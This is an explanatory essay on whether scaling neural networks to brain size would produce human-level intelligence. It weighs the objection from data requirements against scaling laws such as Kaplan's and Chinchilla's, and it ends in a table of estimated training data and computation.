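# Will scaling neural networks to brain size produce human-level intelligence? The argument from data requirements

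## What does the scaling hope claim, and what is the objection?

The scaling hope is that larger neural networks, more data and more computing power will produce human-level intelligence without a fundamentally new method. A neural network is a system of many simple connected units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, which training sets from data. The usual yardstick is the human brain, which has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells affect one another. Some researchers expect a network with about that many adjustable numbers to match what people can do if it has enough data to learn from. An online essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, goes further and treats intelligence as largely solved, a matter of using enough computing power to find programs that predict well.

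Critics have long argued that the number of examples a network must learn from to get every case of a problem right may rise steeply as the problem gets larger, such as when there are longer numbers to multiply or more blocks to stack. If so, there won't be enough examples for the larger problems, and a bigger network won't fix that.

### Networks and training

The units of a network usually sit in layers. In the standard design described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, input units receive the data (such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph), output units give the answer, and hidden units lie between them. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. These connection strengths make up most of the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers.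 People often compare a parameter to a synapse, but the comparison is loose, since most network research ignores the differences between kinds of nerve cell and the effects of hormones. Here, "brain-sized network" means only a network with about as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

Training starts from random parameters. In the simplest version, developers collect pairs of inputs and correct outputs, run an input through the network, and score how far its output is from the correct one. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the cycle repeats many times. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that this mechanism underlies most of modern AI, including systems that do not appear to use it. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns in its first stage of training to predict the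 next word of a text, so the text itself provides the correct outputs. Developers put billions or trillions of examples through a model at that stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The goal of training a neural network is for it to be right on new cases, which researchers call generalisation. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training set and still be useless on any other question. Many different functions fit the same training data but give different outputs everywhere else, so how well the network generalises depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some of those functions rather than others.

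"New" can mean more than one thing. A network trained on three-digit sums may be given a three-digit sum that was not in its training set, or a thirty-digit sum. Success on the first does not guarantee success on the second, and much of the dispute is about this difference.

### What "connectionist" means

The older literature calls all this connectionism. In the 1980s the word referred to a research programme in psychology as much as to a kind of software. James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton hoped in 1986 that networks of simple units would explain human thinking where conventional computational theories had failed. Their opponents, the classicists, thought of the mind as something like a digital computer that manipulates strings of symbols according to rules. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn complained in 1988 that connectionism treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical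 modeling", and as late as 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that such models would, for reasons of principle, never explain structured thought. Rothschild, who quotes all of them, thinks the critics favoured the wrong approach.

Some connectionists held that the brain is a neural network that, at a more abstract level of description, runs a symbolic processor. If they are right, a network's success would not show that rules and symbols are unnecessary.

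### One small problem: addition

Darwiche (2017) observes in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* that any behaviour, intelligent or not, amounts to a function from inputs to outputs. The normative function for a problem gives the correct or best answer for every instance, such as the best move in every chess position or the right sum for every pair of numbers. Problem size measures how large an instance is. For addition, it can be defined as n, the number of digits in each of the two numbers.

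There are 100 pairs of one-digit numbers to add. Each extra digit in both numbers multiplies the count by 100, so there are 10,000 pairs at two digits, a million at three and 10²⁰ at ten. A learner that memorized the sums would need to see every pair. Children instead work from right to left, adding the two digits in each column and carrying a one if necessary. Each column has only 200 possible cases (ten digits, times ten digits, times carry or no carry), and these cover numbers of any length.

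A table of the normative function for addition would be astronomically large, but a tiny rule specifies the same function. A network may need a number of examples comparable to the size of the table or to the size of the rule, depending on its inductive bias and on what the examples show it. Addition is also an easy case because it has a known short rule. Nobody has a short rule for the best move in chess, and there may not be one.

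Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to learn a function to a given accuracy. Lecture slides from UT Dallas relate it directly to the size of the problem. It can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania describe a simple hidden rule over 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to go through, and explain how a learner can still do well after a modest number of examples. This guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the training cases, so it does not cover thirty-digit sums after training on three-digit ones.

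### Ways of reaching an answer

A trained network can produce its answer in a single pass, running the input through its layers once without writing down intermediate results. The calculation then has only as many successive steps as the network has layers, however hard the problem is. This would be similar to a person stating the sum of two long numbers at a glance.

A language model can also write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. This is closer to working on paper. Search is a different method, in which a program finds an answer by trying possible actions and comparing where they lead, as chess programs have done for decades. Some systems add a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct.

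Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, contrasts learners with solvers. A learner derives a function from data and then applies it. A solver needs no training. It computes the answer from a description of the particular problem, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Geffner also pointed out that neural networks at the time took inputs of a fixed size. This is harmless in chess or Go, where the board size never changes, but not in Blocks world, a toy planning problem in which the task is to restack any number of blocks. Current language models accept texts of varying length, so they can at least read a larger instance, though they may not solve it correctly.

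### What counts as human-level

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) had answered yes that February. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some of the older definitions of AGI years ago and still falls short of others.

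"Human-level intelligence" has no agreed definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) denies that "human-level" has any fixed reference point, because people differ in upbringing, schooling and the tools they have. Someone with pen and paper, for example, can add fifty-digit numbers that they could not add in their head. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the rival definitions by whether a system must already perform tasks or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. They add that people are not general at all, only good at the tasks that mattered for their survival.

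*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, rather than the pooled skill of all experts, and leaves out physical abilities. This report uses a similar working definition, in which human-level intelligence is the ability to learn and do, at about human standard, the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The definition covers only results, so a machine that adds correctly by a procedure no person would use is still adding at human level. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like" for this reason.

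### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the objection runs:

1. A neural network learns a function from examples.
2. Human-level intelligence requires right answers on problems of many sizes, including new ones.
3. The number of examples a network needs grows rapidly with problem size.
4. Examples are in limited supply.

Therefore making networks larger is not enough.

The conclusion that size alone is not enough is weaker than it looks, because people who hold the scaling hope can accept it. They also want more data and more computing power. The argument counts against their view only because premises 3 and 4 together imply that the data will run out.

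Premise 1 is hard to deny as it stands, but one can deny that a network has to learn the normative function for the whole problem. Perhaps it learns only how to take the next step, and a chain of thought or a search strings the steps together. It would then need good examples of steps, and there may be far fewer kinds of step than kinds of problem. If such a system handled problem sizes at which a single pass fails, it would undercut the premise in the form the objection relies on. But if the added procedure was responsible for the success, it would be unclear how much of the credit belonged to scale. Darwiche denied that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, was a neural network at all, because it combined networks with search and other techniques that were decades old.

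Premise 2 is false if "right" means "best possible", because people do not compute normative functions. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, plays poorly compared with a good program, and a machine that matches human performance may be as fallible as he is. This objection does not refute a more modest reading of the premise. Someone who has learned column addition can, with paper and patience, add numbers longer than any they have met before. Refuting the modest reading would require showing that human competence also fails beyond familiar sizes, even with paper.

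Premise 3 can be tested fairly cleanly by training a network on small instances of a problem, trying it on much larger ones, and measuring how many extra examples it needs to stay accurate. "Rapidly" has to mean something like exponentially, so that each step up in size multiplies the number of examples by a fixed factor. If the requirement rises gently, or stops rising because the network has learned a rule like the column method, the premise fails for that problem. The premise could easily be false of addition and true of chess, so no single result is likely to settle it.

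On premise 4, the supply of human writing is finite, but examples for some problems are easy to generate. A calculator can produce correct sums indefinitely, and a game-playing program can play against itself. In mathematics and programming, developers already reward models for answers that pass a verifier's check, a method the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the standard ones. The premise is therefore wrong wherever there is an easy, reliable way to get correct answers, unless the amount of data required truly grows exponentially. For example, no calculator will get through all 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers.

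### Two reasons for needing more data

Both sides talk about needing "more data", and they often mean different things by it.

One reason to use more data is that the network is larger. Even if the task stays the same, such as predicting ordinary text, a network with more parameters has more numbers to set and can represent more functions, so developers normally train it on more examples. Researchers describe the results with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a network's error from its size, its data and its training computation. The returns diminish. As the blog post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes, a model with twice the parameters or twice the data does not perform twice as well.

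The other reason a network may need more data is that the problem itself gets larger. If a network of fixed size goes from adding three-digit numbers to adding six-digit numbers, the number of possible pairs rises from a million to a trillion. How many more examples it then needs is a question of sample complexity, which a scaling law for text does not settle. Such a law describes average error over a fixed mixture of cases. If most sums in the mixture are short, the average error can fall a lot while the network still gets every long sum wrong.

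How many examples a particular problem requires is a separate question from how much text a brain-sized network needs. A proof that some problem needs twice as many examples for every extra digit would not, by itself, show how much text the network needs. And even if the network needed more text than people have ever written, it might still be able to learn to add.

The requirements for network size and data are related in one respect, because a larger problem may need a larger network to represent its function. Darwiche asks whether the function a network is meant to capture has a compact enough representation, and whether it can be estimated from the available data. Extra parameters help with representation, but the objection is about estimation.

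## Why do some researchers expect scale to be enough?

Some researchers hoped scale would be enough well before anyone could train a large network. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on weak computers and estimated how much computing power a human mind needs.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers of that power in the 2020s.

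The figure is rough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that an earlier estimate, which he scaled up by the number of nerve cells, was ten times lower. He checked the 1998 figure against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a computer with about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for the figure.

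Moravec's account of AI's history is more persuasive. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but tight budgets kept the typical AI program at about a million instructions a second. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. Faster machines also changed how character readers worked. In the late 1980s they used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but on machines ten times faster they learned letter shapes from examples. However, Moravec estimated only the speed and memory a humanlike machine would need, not how many examples it would have to learn from.

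### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) drew a more general conclusion from the same history. Sutton is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, that this helps for a while and then stalls, and that the breakthrough comes from a simpler method that uses more computing power. Deep Blue won at chess by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to researchers' failure to plan for computing getting exponentially cheaper.

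People who expect scale to be enough often quote this essay, but Sutton claims less in it than they do. He says two methods seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and a program that searches needs more than a large network. He also notes that modern vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image. Someone could accept his whole account of AI's history and still think that human-level intelligence will require another general method.

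The history of games also supports a more cautious reading. In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a post from the early days of ChatGPT, Joar Skalse notes that a classic search method with clever hand-written rules can beat anyone at chess but could never have done so at Go. A technique that solves one version of a problem often can't be extended to the next, and it is hard to tell from the first success whether it can.

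### GPT-3 and the strong scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Its design was about two years old, and it was trained to predict the next piece of text. Yet it could learn a task it had not been specifically trained for, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in the prompt.

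This persuaded the writer Gwern Branwen, who had long thought such hopes resembled numerology. He had expected the gains from size to fade at around 100 billion parameters, but they hadn't. His *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) sets out the strong form of the view, which is that once researchers have a design they can enlarge more or less uniformly, they need only train bigger networks on more varied data. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen contrasts this with a weak form, which he attributes to the AI laboratory DeepMind as it was in 2020, in which each part of an intelligent system gets better with size but people still have to invent the parts one by one.

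Jared Kaplan takes a position similar to the strong form in *Human Level AI by 2030?*, the slides from a talk he gave some time after 2021. Kaplan works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He holds that AI progress has been easy, that it comes mainly from more resources, and that simple methods at large scale have replaced complicated algorithms. He estimated that the largest training runs of the time used about 10²⁵ operations, more than his "ultra naive" figure of 3 × 10²⁴ for a human brain over a lifetime.

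Kaplan considered the likely obstacles and found none of them compelling. Reasoning had been roughly his biggest doubt until models began to use a "scratch pad" for intermediate steps. He expected models to learn long-term planning by imitating people, and thought the only real difficulty would be recognizing and fixing mistakes. He called running out of data a real concern, but expected more internet text and video to make up the shortage.

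He also granted that current systems learn perhaps 1,000 times less efficiently than people, or worse, but called this irrelevant because a system's effect on the world depends on what it can do, not on how it learned. That is reasonable as long as there are plenty of examples to learn from. If the number of examples needed rises steeply with the size of the problem, a learner that starts out a thousand times less efficient will run out of them sooner.

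### From predicting words to everything else

None of this yet explains why a network trained to predict text should end up able to do anything else. Skalse reconstructs the usual argument as follows:

1. Next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that a system that solved it could solve every other problem in AI.
2. Language models predict better, smoothly, as they get more parameters, training and data, and the trend levels off no lower than human performance.

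Therefore anyone who keeps enlarging language models will eventually reach human-level intelligence.

The case for premise 1 is that one can turn any question into a prediction problem. If one writes an exam question followed by the word "Answer", the text that should come next is the answer. Many researchers believe that answering questions as well as a person would take the full range of human abilities.

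Branwen gives a more detailed version, which follows a model's error as it falls. Branwen measures the error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers the model would still need to identify the next character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces it to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the model's own writing sounds human for a few sentences. Branwen estimates that people reach about 0.7. The remaining gap contains the mistakes that matter, such as forgetting that someone in a story has died or expecting ice cream to melt in a freezer. Branwen asks on what grounds anyone could deny that a model understood if it made none of these mistakes and predicted every text as well as a person could.

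The same numbers can also be used to argue against Branwen. A model that always gives Janelle the right pronoun gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she". Errors of logic are rarer still, so correcting them barely changes the average, and training only weakly favors correcting them. Branwen recognized this problem and wrote that the argument had never convinced him by itself, partly because a model might need more text than exists before it learned to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving as predicted.

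The human benchmark is also a problem. According to Skalse, even GPT-1, a much smaller model from 2018, guessed the next word correctly more often than people do, and it plainly wasn't intelligent. This seems to conflict with Branwen's claim that people were still ahead in 2020, but the two use different measures. Skalse counts correct guesses, while Branwen looks at how much information the model lacks. One commenter on Skalse's post suspected that people predict better when they aren't doing it consciously, in which case tests of explicit guessing underestimate them. But if Skalse is right about accuracy, matching people at guessing words is not enough for intelligence, and the argument needs revising.

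Skalse offers two ways to repair the argument. The first is that a network approaching the best possible prediction must develop internal machinery for all or most of the tasks that require intelligence, though engineers might then have to extract the pieces and assemble them into something useful. The second is that the limit of the trend lies so far above human performance at prediction that a model near it would answer questions at human level when asked, without any such extraction.

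Skalse thinks the claim about internal machinery is much less clear than the other. Search turned out to be enough for a machine to play great chess, though people once assumed it would need abstract ideas such as controlling the centre. Similarly, a huge collection of shallow rules of thumb might predict text very well. A commenter replied with the example of a model that is given the scrambled sum "= 32 44 +" and has to predict the missing number. The sensible candidates are 76, 12 and −12, and the model can't find them without adding and subtracting. The commenter also asked why a huge collection of rules of thumb couldn't amount to intelligence, and Skalse conceded that on a loose enough definition it could.

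A sceptic can also accept that models will keep getting better at prediction but deny that this will achieve much. *larger language models may disappoint you* forecast that GPT-3's successors would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at such reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. Models have since become far better at reasoning than that forecast allowed. But they have also had a good deal of training beyond next-word prediction, so the failed forecast doesn't show that prediction alone would have produced this improvement.

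### The lookup table

Skalse's best objection is to the word "eventually". A program could store all its training text in a table. Given some words, it would look for the same words in the table and return whatever most often came next, or guess at random if it didn't find them. Its predictions would improve with more text, and with enough text and memory they would become as accurate as the unpredictability of language permits. The program therefore meets premise 2, and if predicting that accurately is enough for human-level question answering, the argument implies that the program would be intelligent.

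Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table that looks at the previous twenty words would have about 10⁹⁴ possible entries. Most would be gibberish, but even if each word had only ten sensible successors, more than 10²³ sensible strings would remain, and Kaplan estimates that the whole human-generated internet contains about 10¹⁵ words. The argument therefore also assumes that language models get good enough with a practical amount of data and computing power. Skalse considered it unclear whether they would.

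A lookup table needs a separate entry for every case, just as a learner who memorises sums has to learn each one separately. The obvious reply is that a neural network generalises to cases outside its training data, which a lookup table by construction can't do.

Branwen suggests why a network might learn to add instead of memorising sums. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so early in training memorising takes less space. But text from the internet contains far too many sums for that. As the examples accumulate, the memorising parts of the network grow unwieldy and predict worse than a part that has learned the procedure, and eventually addition itself is the simplest way to fit the data. This mechanism is plausible, but Branwen offered it as a conjecture about GPT-3, not as something observed inside it.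 And if people mostly write down short sums, training does little to favour a procedure that also works for long ones.

Skalse gives an example of a network missing a rule that looks obvious. If a simple network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, is trained to copy binary numbers using only odd ones, it fails on even numbers. Every odd number in binary ends in 1, so during training the network can always output 1 as the last digit instead of copying it. The network could have represented the copying rule, but its inductive bias didn't favour that rule over the alternatives. Skalse acknowledges that newer designs, and models that write out their steps, come much closer to handling general rules.

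The psychologist Gary Marcus has made the broader complaint since 1998. In *Breaking news*, he accepts that networks aren't lookup tables, but holds that they generalise only within the space their training examples cover and have considerable trouble outside it. He argues that they therefore need ever more examples, and that demand will eventually exceed supply. He was responding to a preprint that found that models trained on more than one kind of data, such as pictures and text, needed exponentially more data for linear gains in performance. That finding concerns a fixed set of tasks rather than problems of growing size.

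Later in the comments, Skalse restated the worry in terms of inductive bias. A random forest, an older method in which many simple decision rules vote on the answer, also keeps improving with data, but few people expect a giant one to become intelligent. So if enlarging a language model would work where enlarging a random forest wouldn't, the reason would be the language model's preference for the right kind of function. Skalse's critic didn't entirely rule out the giant random forest but agreed that it was less likely to work, reasoning that researchers would probably have noticed by now if random forests generalised better. They still disagreed about how good the inductive bias of networks is, which only experiments on new and larger cases can settle.

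### Arguments that would also rule out people

Several of Skalse's other objections concern how networks are built. One is the classicists' claim that thought needs discrete symbols, whereas networks use continuous quantities. Another is that an intelligent system should be able to run programs, while a network resembles a fixed circuit. A third is that networks lose old knowledge when they learn new things.

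The same critic tested such arguments by asking whether they would also show that people aren't intelligent. The strength of a signal between nerve cells doesn't look like a discrete symbol either. A brain has a finite number of cells in a particular arrangement, so it is as much a circuit as any network. People also forget all the time. Networks are said to memorise without understanding, but most people can find their way around in three dimensions and would be lost in ten, which by the same standard suggests that they have merely memorised some tricks for three.

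Skalse replied that brains and networks may differ in how they come to be wired. A network could hold symbol-like representations, but gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting its parameters, may never find them. The brain probably doesn't learn by gradient descent or start as a blank slate. That could well be true, but the argument then rests entirely on the difference in learning methods, and Skalse's original objections supply little evidence about that difference. The critic's test works well against arguments of the form "a thing made of simple units could never do this".

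Each person learns to talk, reason and add within a few years, from far less text than a language model reads. The existence of brains therefore supports the view that some network of simple units can become intelligent from a modest number of examples. It doesn't show whether the networks engineers know how to train can do the same.

### Bigger brains

Comparing human brains with those of other primates suggests a more direct argument for scale. Branwen notes that human brains look much like enlarged versions of other primates' brains, and no one has found an organ of intelligence that only humans have. If evolution produced human intelligence largely by enlarging the primate brain, engineers might be able to produce it by enlarging neural networks.

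Across species, rough rankings of intelligence rise with brain size and the number of nerve cells, but it takes a lot of extra brain to make a noticeable difference. Primates also gain more from a given increase than most other animals do, so size can't be the only factor. The rankings are a poor measure of intelligence, because they reflect how clever people judge each species to be.

Beren Millidge has pointed out that differences between people are puzzling if brains follow the same kind of slow curve as networks. People differ enormously in what they can do intellectually, and brain size accounts for only a modest part of the variation. No healthy adult has twice as many nerve cells as another, and on such a curve even a doubling should hardly matter. On the curve that Branwen used for GPT-3, doubling the computation lowers the prediction error by about 3%.

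Millidge considers several explanations for why people seem to differ so much in intelligence. Near the human level, a tiny improvement in prediction might make many more tasks possible, so small differences in the underlying ability would look huge in practice. Or the differences might really be small, and seem large because intelligence tests leave out whatever nearly everyone or no one can do. Harmful mutations might make some brains noisier than others, which would hurt long chains of thought more than the instant recognition of a face. Or brains of the same size might differ in ability because their fine wiring differs. Millidge leans towards a mixture of the prediction and mutation explanations, with some distortion from the tests, but isn't confident in any of it.

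If small gains in prediction make many new tasks possible, enlarging networks should improve their abilities far more than the error curves suggest. If noise or wiring explains most of the variation, a brain-sized network might still be far less capable than an ordinary person, because the number of connections was not the main cause. The comparison with brains can't settle which explanation is right, so until other evidence does, it is weak evidence for or against scale being enough.

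### Who expects what

In 2020 the strong scaling hypothesis was a minority view. Branwen associated it with Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI, and thought that Google's laboratories didn't share it. Sutskever said that all the ideas had already existed, and that the field had lacked data, computing power and the conviction that the combination would work. Geoffrey Hinton joked that, extrapolating from GPT-3, the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2⁴². Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) recounts that by January 2025 Sutskever and Amodei were crediting the discovery of scaling laws with the rapid growth of leading models. Researchers can believe that scale produced the progress so far and still think that reaching human-level intelligence will require something else.

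Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In a conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He expects this to take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" first, but acknowledges that many in the field think they already have the right approach and only need to scale it up.

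Part of LeCun's reasoning restates the objection from data. Developers train a language model on expert answers to common questions, but there are endless possible questions, and a system that seemed brilliant can fail on a version it wasn't trained on. A person in a new situation can imagine the results of different actions and pick one that works. LeCun wants machines to plan this way, using an internal model of how the world responds. He grants that some systems built around language models already generate many candidate answers and select the best, which he calls a very primitive kind of search. He has a stake in the matter as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, just as Kaplan has one at Anthropic.

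The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics and 53% in North America. Fewer than 475 people may have answered this question, because participants chose which topics to answer. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and the survey report, AAAI (2025), warns that those respondents selected themselves.

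The question covered every current approach, including systems that combine networks with search, so the result is not only about large language models. The panel behind the report finished its work in spring 2025, so the survey would have missed most of any change of mind that year. In a review of 2025 quoted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), the researcher Samuel Albanie describes colleagues who had been publicly sceptical in 2023 and 2024 quietly starting to adopt the new systems. People can use a tool without accepting the theory behind it, though, and Albanie's colleagues are hardly a random sample.

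## How much data would a brain-sized network need?

Even if scaling a network to brain size would be sufficient, there may be too little data to do it. By the usual rule of thumb, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should train on about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, which average about 0.8 of an English word each. That is roughly seven times a leading estimate of all the usable public text people have written. However, the rule estimates how much data makes the best use of a computing budget. A network can learn a good deal from less data, and people learn from far less.

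### Synapses and parameters

The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per cell on average.

A synapse may do more than a parameter, because its effect also depends on timing and on its recent activity. But a parameter can also do the work of many synapses. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, and a convolutional network applies the same detector across a whole image. The brain can't copy a detector from one part of the visual field to another, so it has to grow separate synapses for each part.

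Comparing computation instead avoids this problem. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) assumes that one second of brain activity is equivalent to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations, and that a network performs about 10 operations per parameter in a single pass. To match one second of brain activity in one pass, a network would then need 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. The essay treats this as an upper bound for any task a person can do within a second, because most tasks probably use only a small part of the brain.

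### The largest networks of 2026

The largest published networks already exceed the low end of that range. In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the same size for its November successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 1.6 trillion for a model that the Chinese company Meituan released that month.

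Most leading American companies keep the sizes of their models secret, but according to Thompson, Elon Musk disclosed in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, recounts that by April 2026 he was also talking of a 10-trillion-parameter model in training. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December.

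Outside estimates of secret model sizes are poor. Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI tested models on obscure facts, assuming that a network can store only so many facts per parameter, and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that Li's code had rounded negative scores up to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that many of the hard questions were ambiguous. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They take the drop as a sign that the method is fragile, and don't claim their own number is right.

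A network with 10¹⁴ parameters would therefore be about 36 times the size of Kimi K3 and ten times the size of Musk's largest network. A network with 10¹⁵ parameters would be ten times larger again.

These totals overstate how much of some current networks is in use at once. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it activates only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 104 billion of 2.8 trillion. The total still seems the better number to compare with synapses for judging how much a network can store. Among open mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total explained 79% of the variation in factual recall, while the active count explained only 51%.

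### The first scaling law

In 2020, data seemed likely to be only a minor problem. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, fell as a power law in parameters, data or computation, as long as the other two weren't limiting it. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

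Larger networks also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues found that the data had to grow only as the 0.74 power of the parameter count to avoid a penalty for having too little, so a network eight times as large needed about five times as much data. To make the best use of a growing computing budget, they recommended even less. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. If its data were scaled up at the 0.74 power, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 33 trillion tokens, and that much text exists.

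The returns to computation were much worse. Forethought points out that, on the same curves, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, but they lower the whole curve without making it less steep.

### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that developers had been making networks too large and training them on too little data. They recommended doubling the data each time the number of parameters doubles. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a quarter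 of the data, and did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The term A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

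Because β is small, the data term shrinks slowly as D grows. Halving the term requires doubling Dᵝ, which means multiplying D by 2 to the power 1/β. With β at 0.28, that is about 12 times as much text. Halving the term a second time requires another factor of 12, or about 144 times the original amount.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their large disagreement with Kaplan's team on the earlier training schedules, which didn't match the length of each run, and also noted that many of the earlier models were very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found a simpler explanation. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each item of the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small network. Leaving them out of the Chinchilla formula, at the sizes Kaplan's team used, roughly reproduces the earlier result. Changing the training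 schedule did not reproduce it in the paper's own experiments.

The Chinchilla formula also had a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. They got 0.37 for β, which means that halving the data term takes about 6.7 times the text instead of 12. One of the lead Chinchilla researchers confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the Chinchilla model itself and the Chinchilla team's other two methods. With the corrected numbers, all three methods agree on about 20.

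That ratio has held up since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) got about 20 under three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters. But the ratio comes from models trained on text. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to measurements of individual cells and got a β of 0.57, which means that halving the data term takes only 3.4 times as much data.

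### Applying the rule to 10¹⁴ parameters

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Running the network forwards takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. The table applies this figure and the 20-token rule to networks of several sizes.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
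| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) | 20,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³² |

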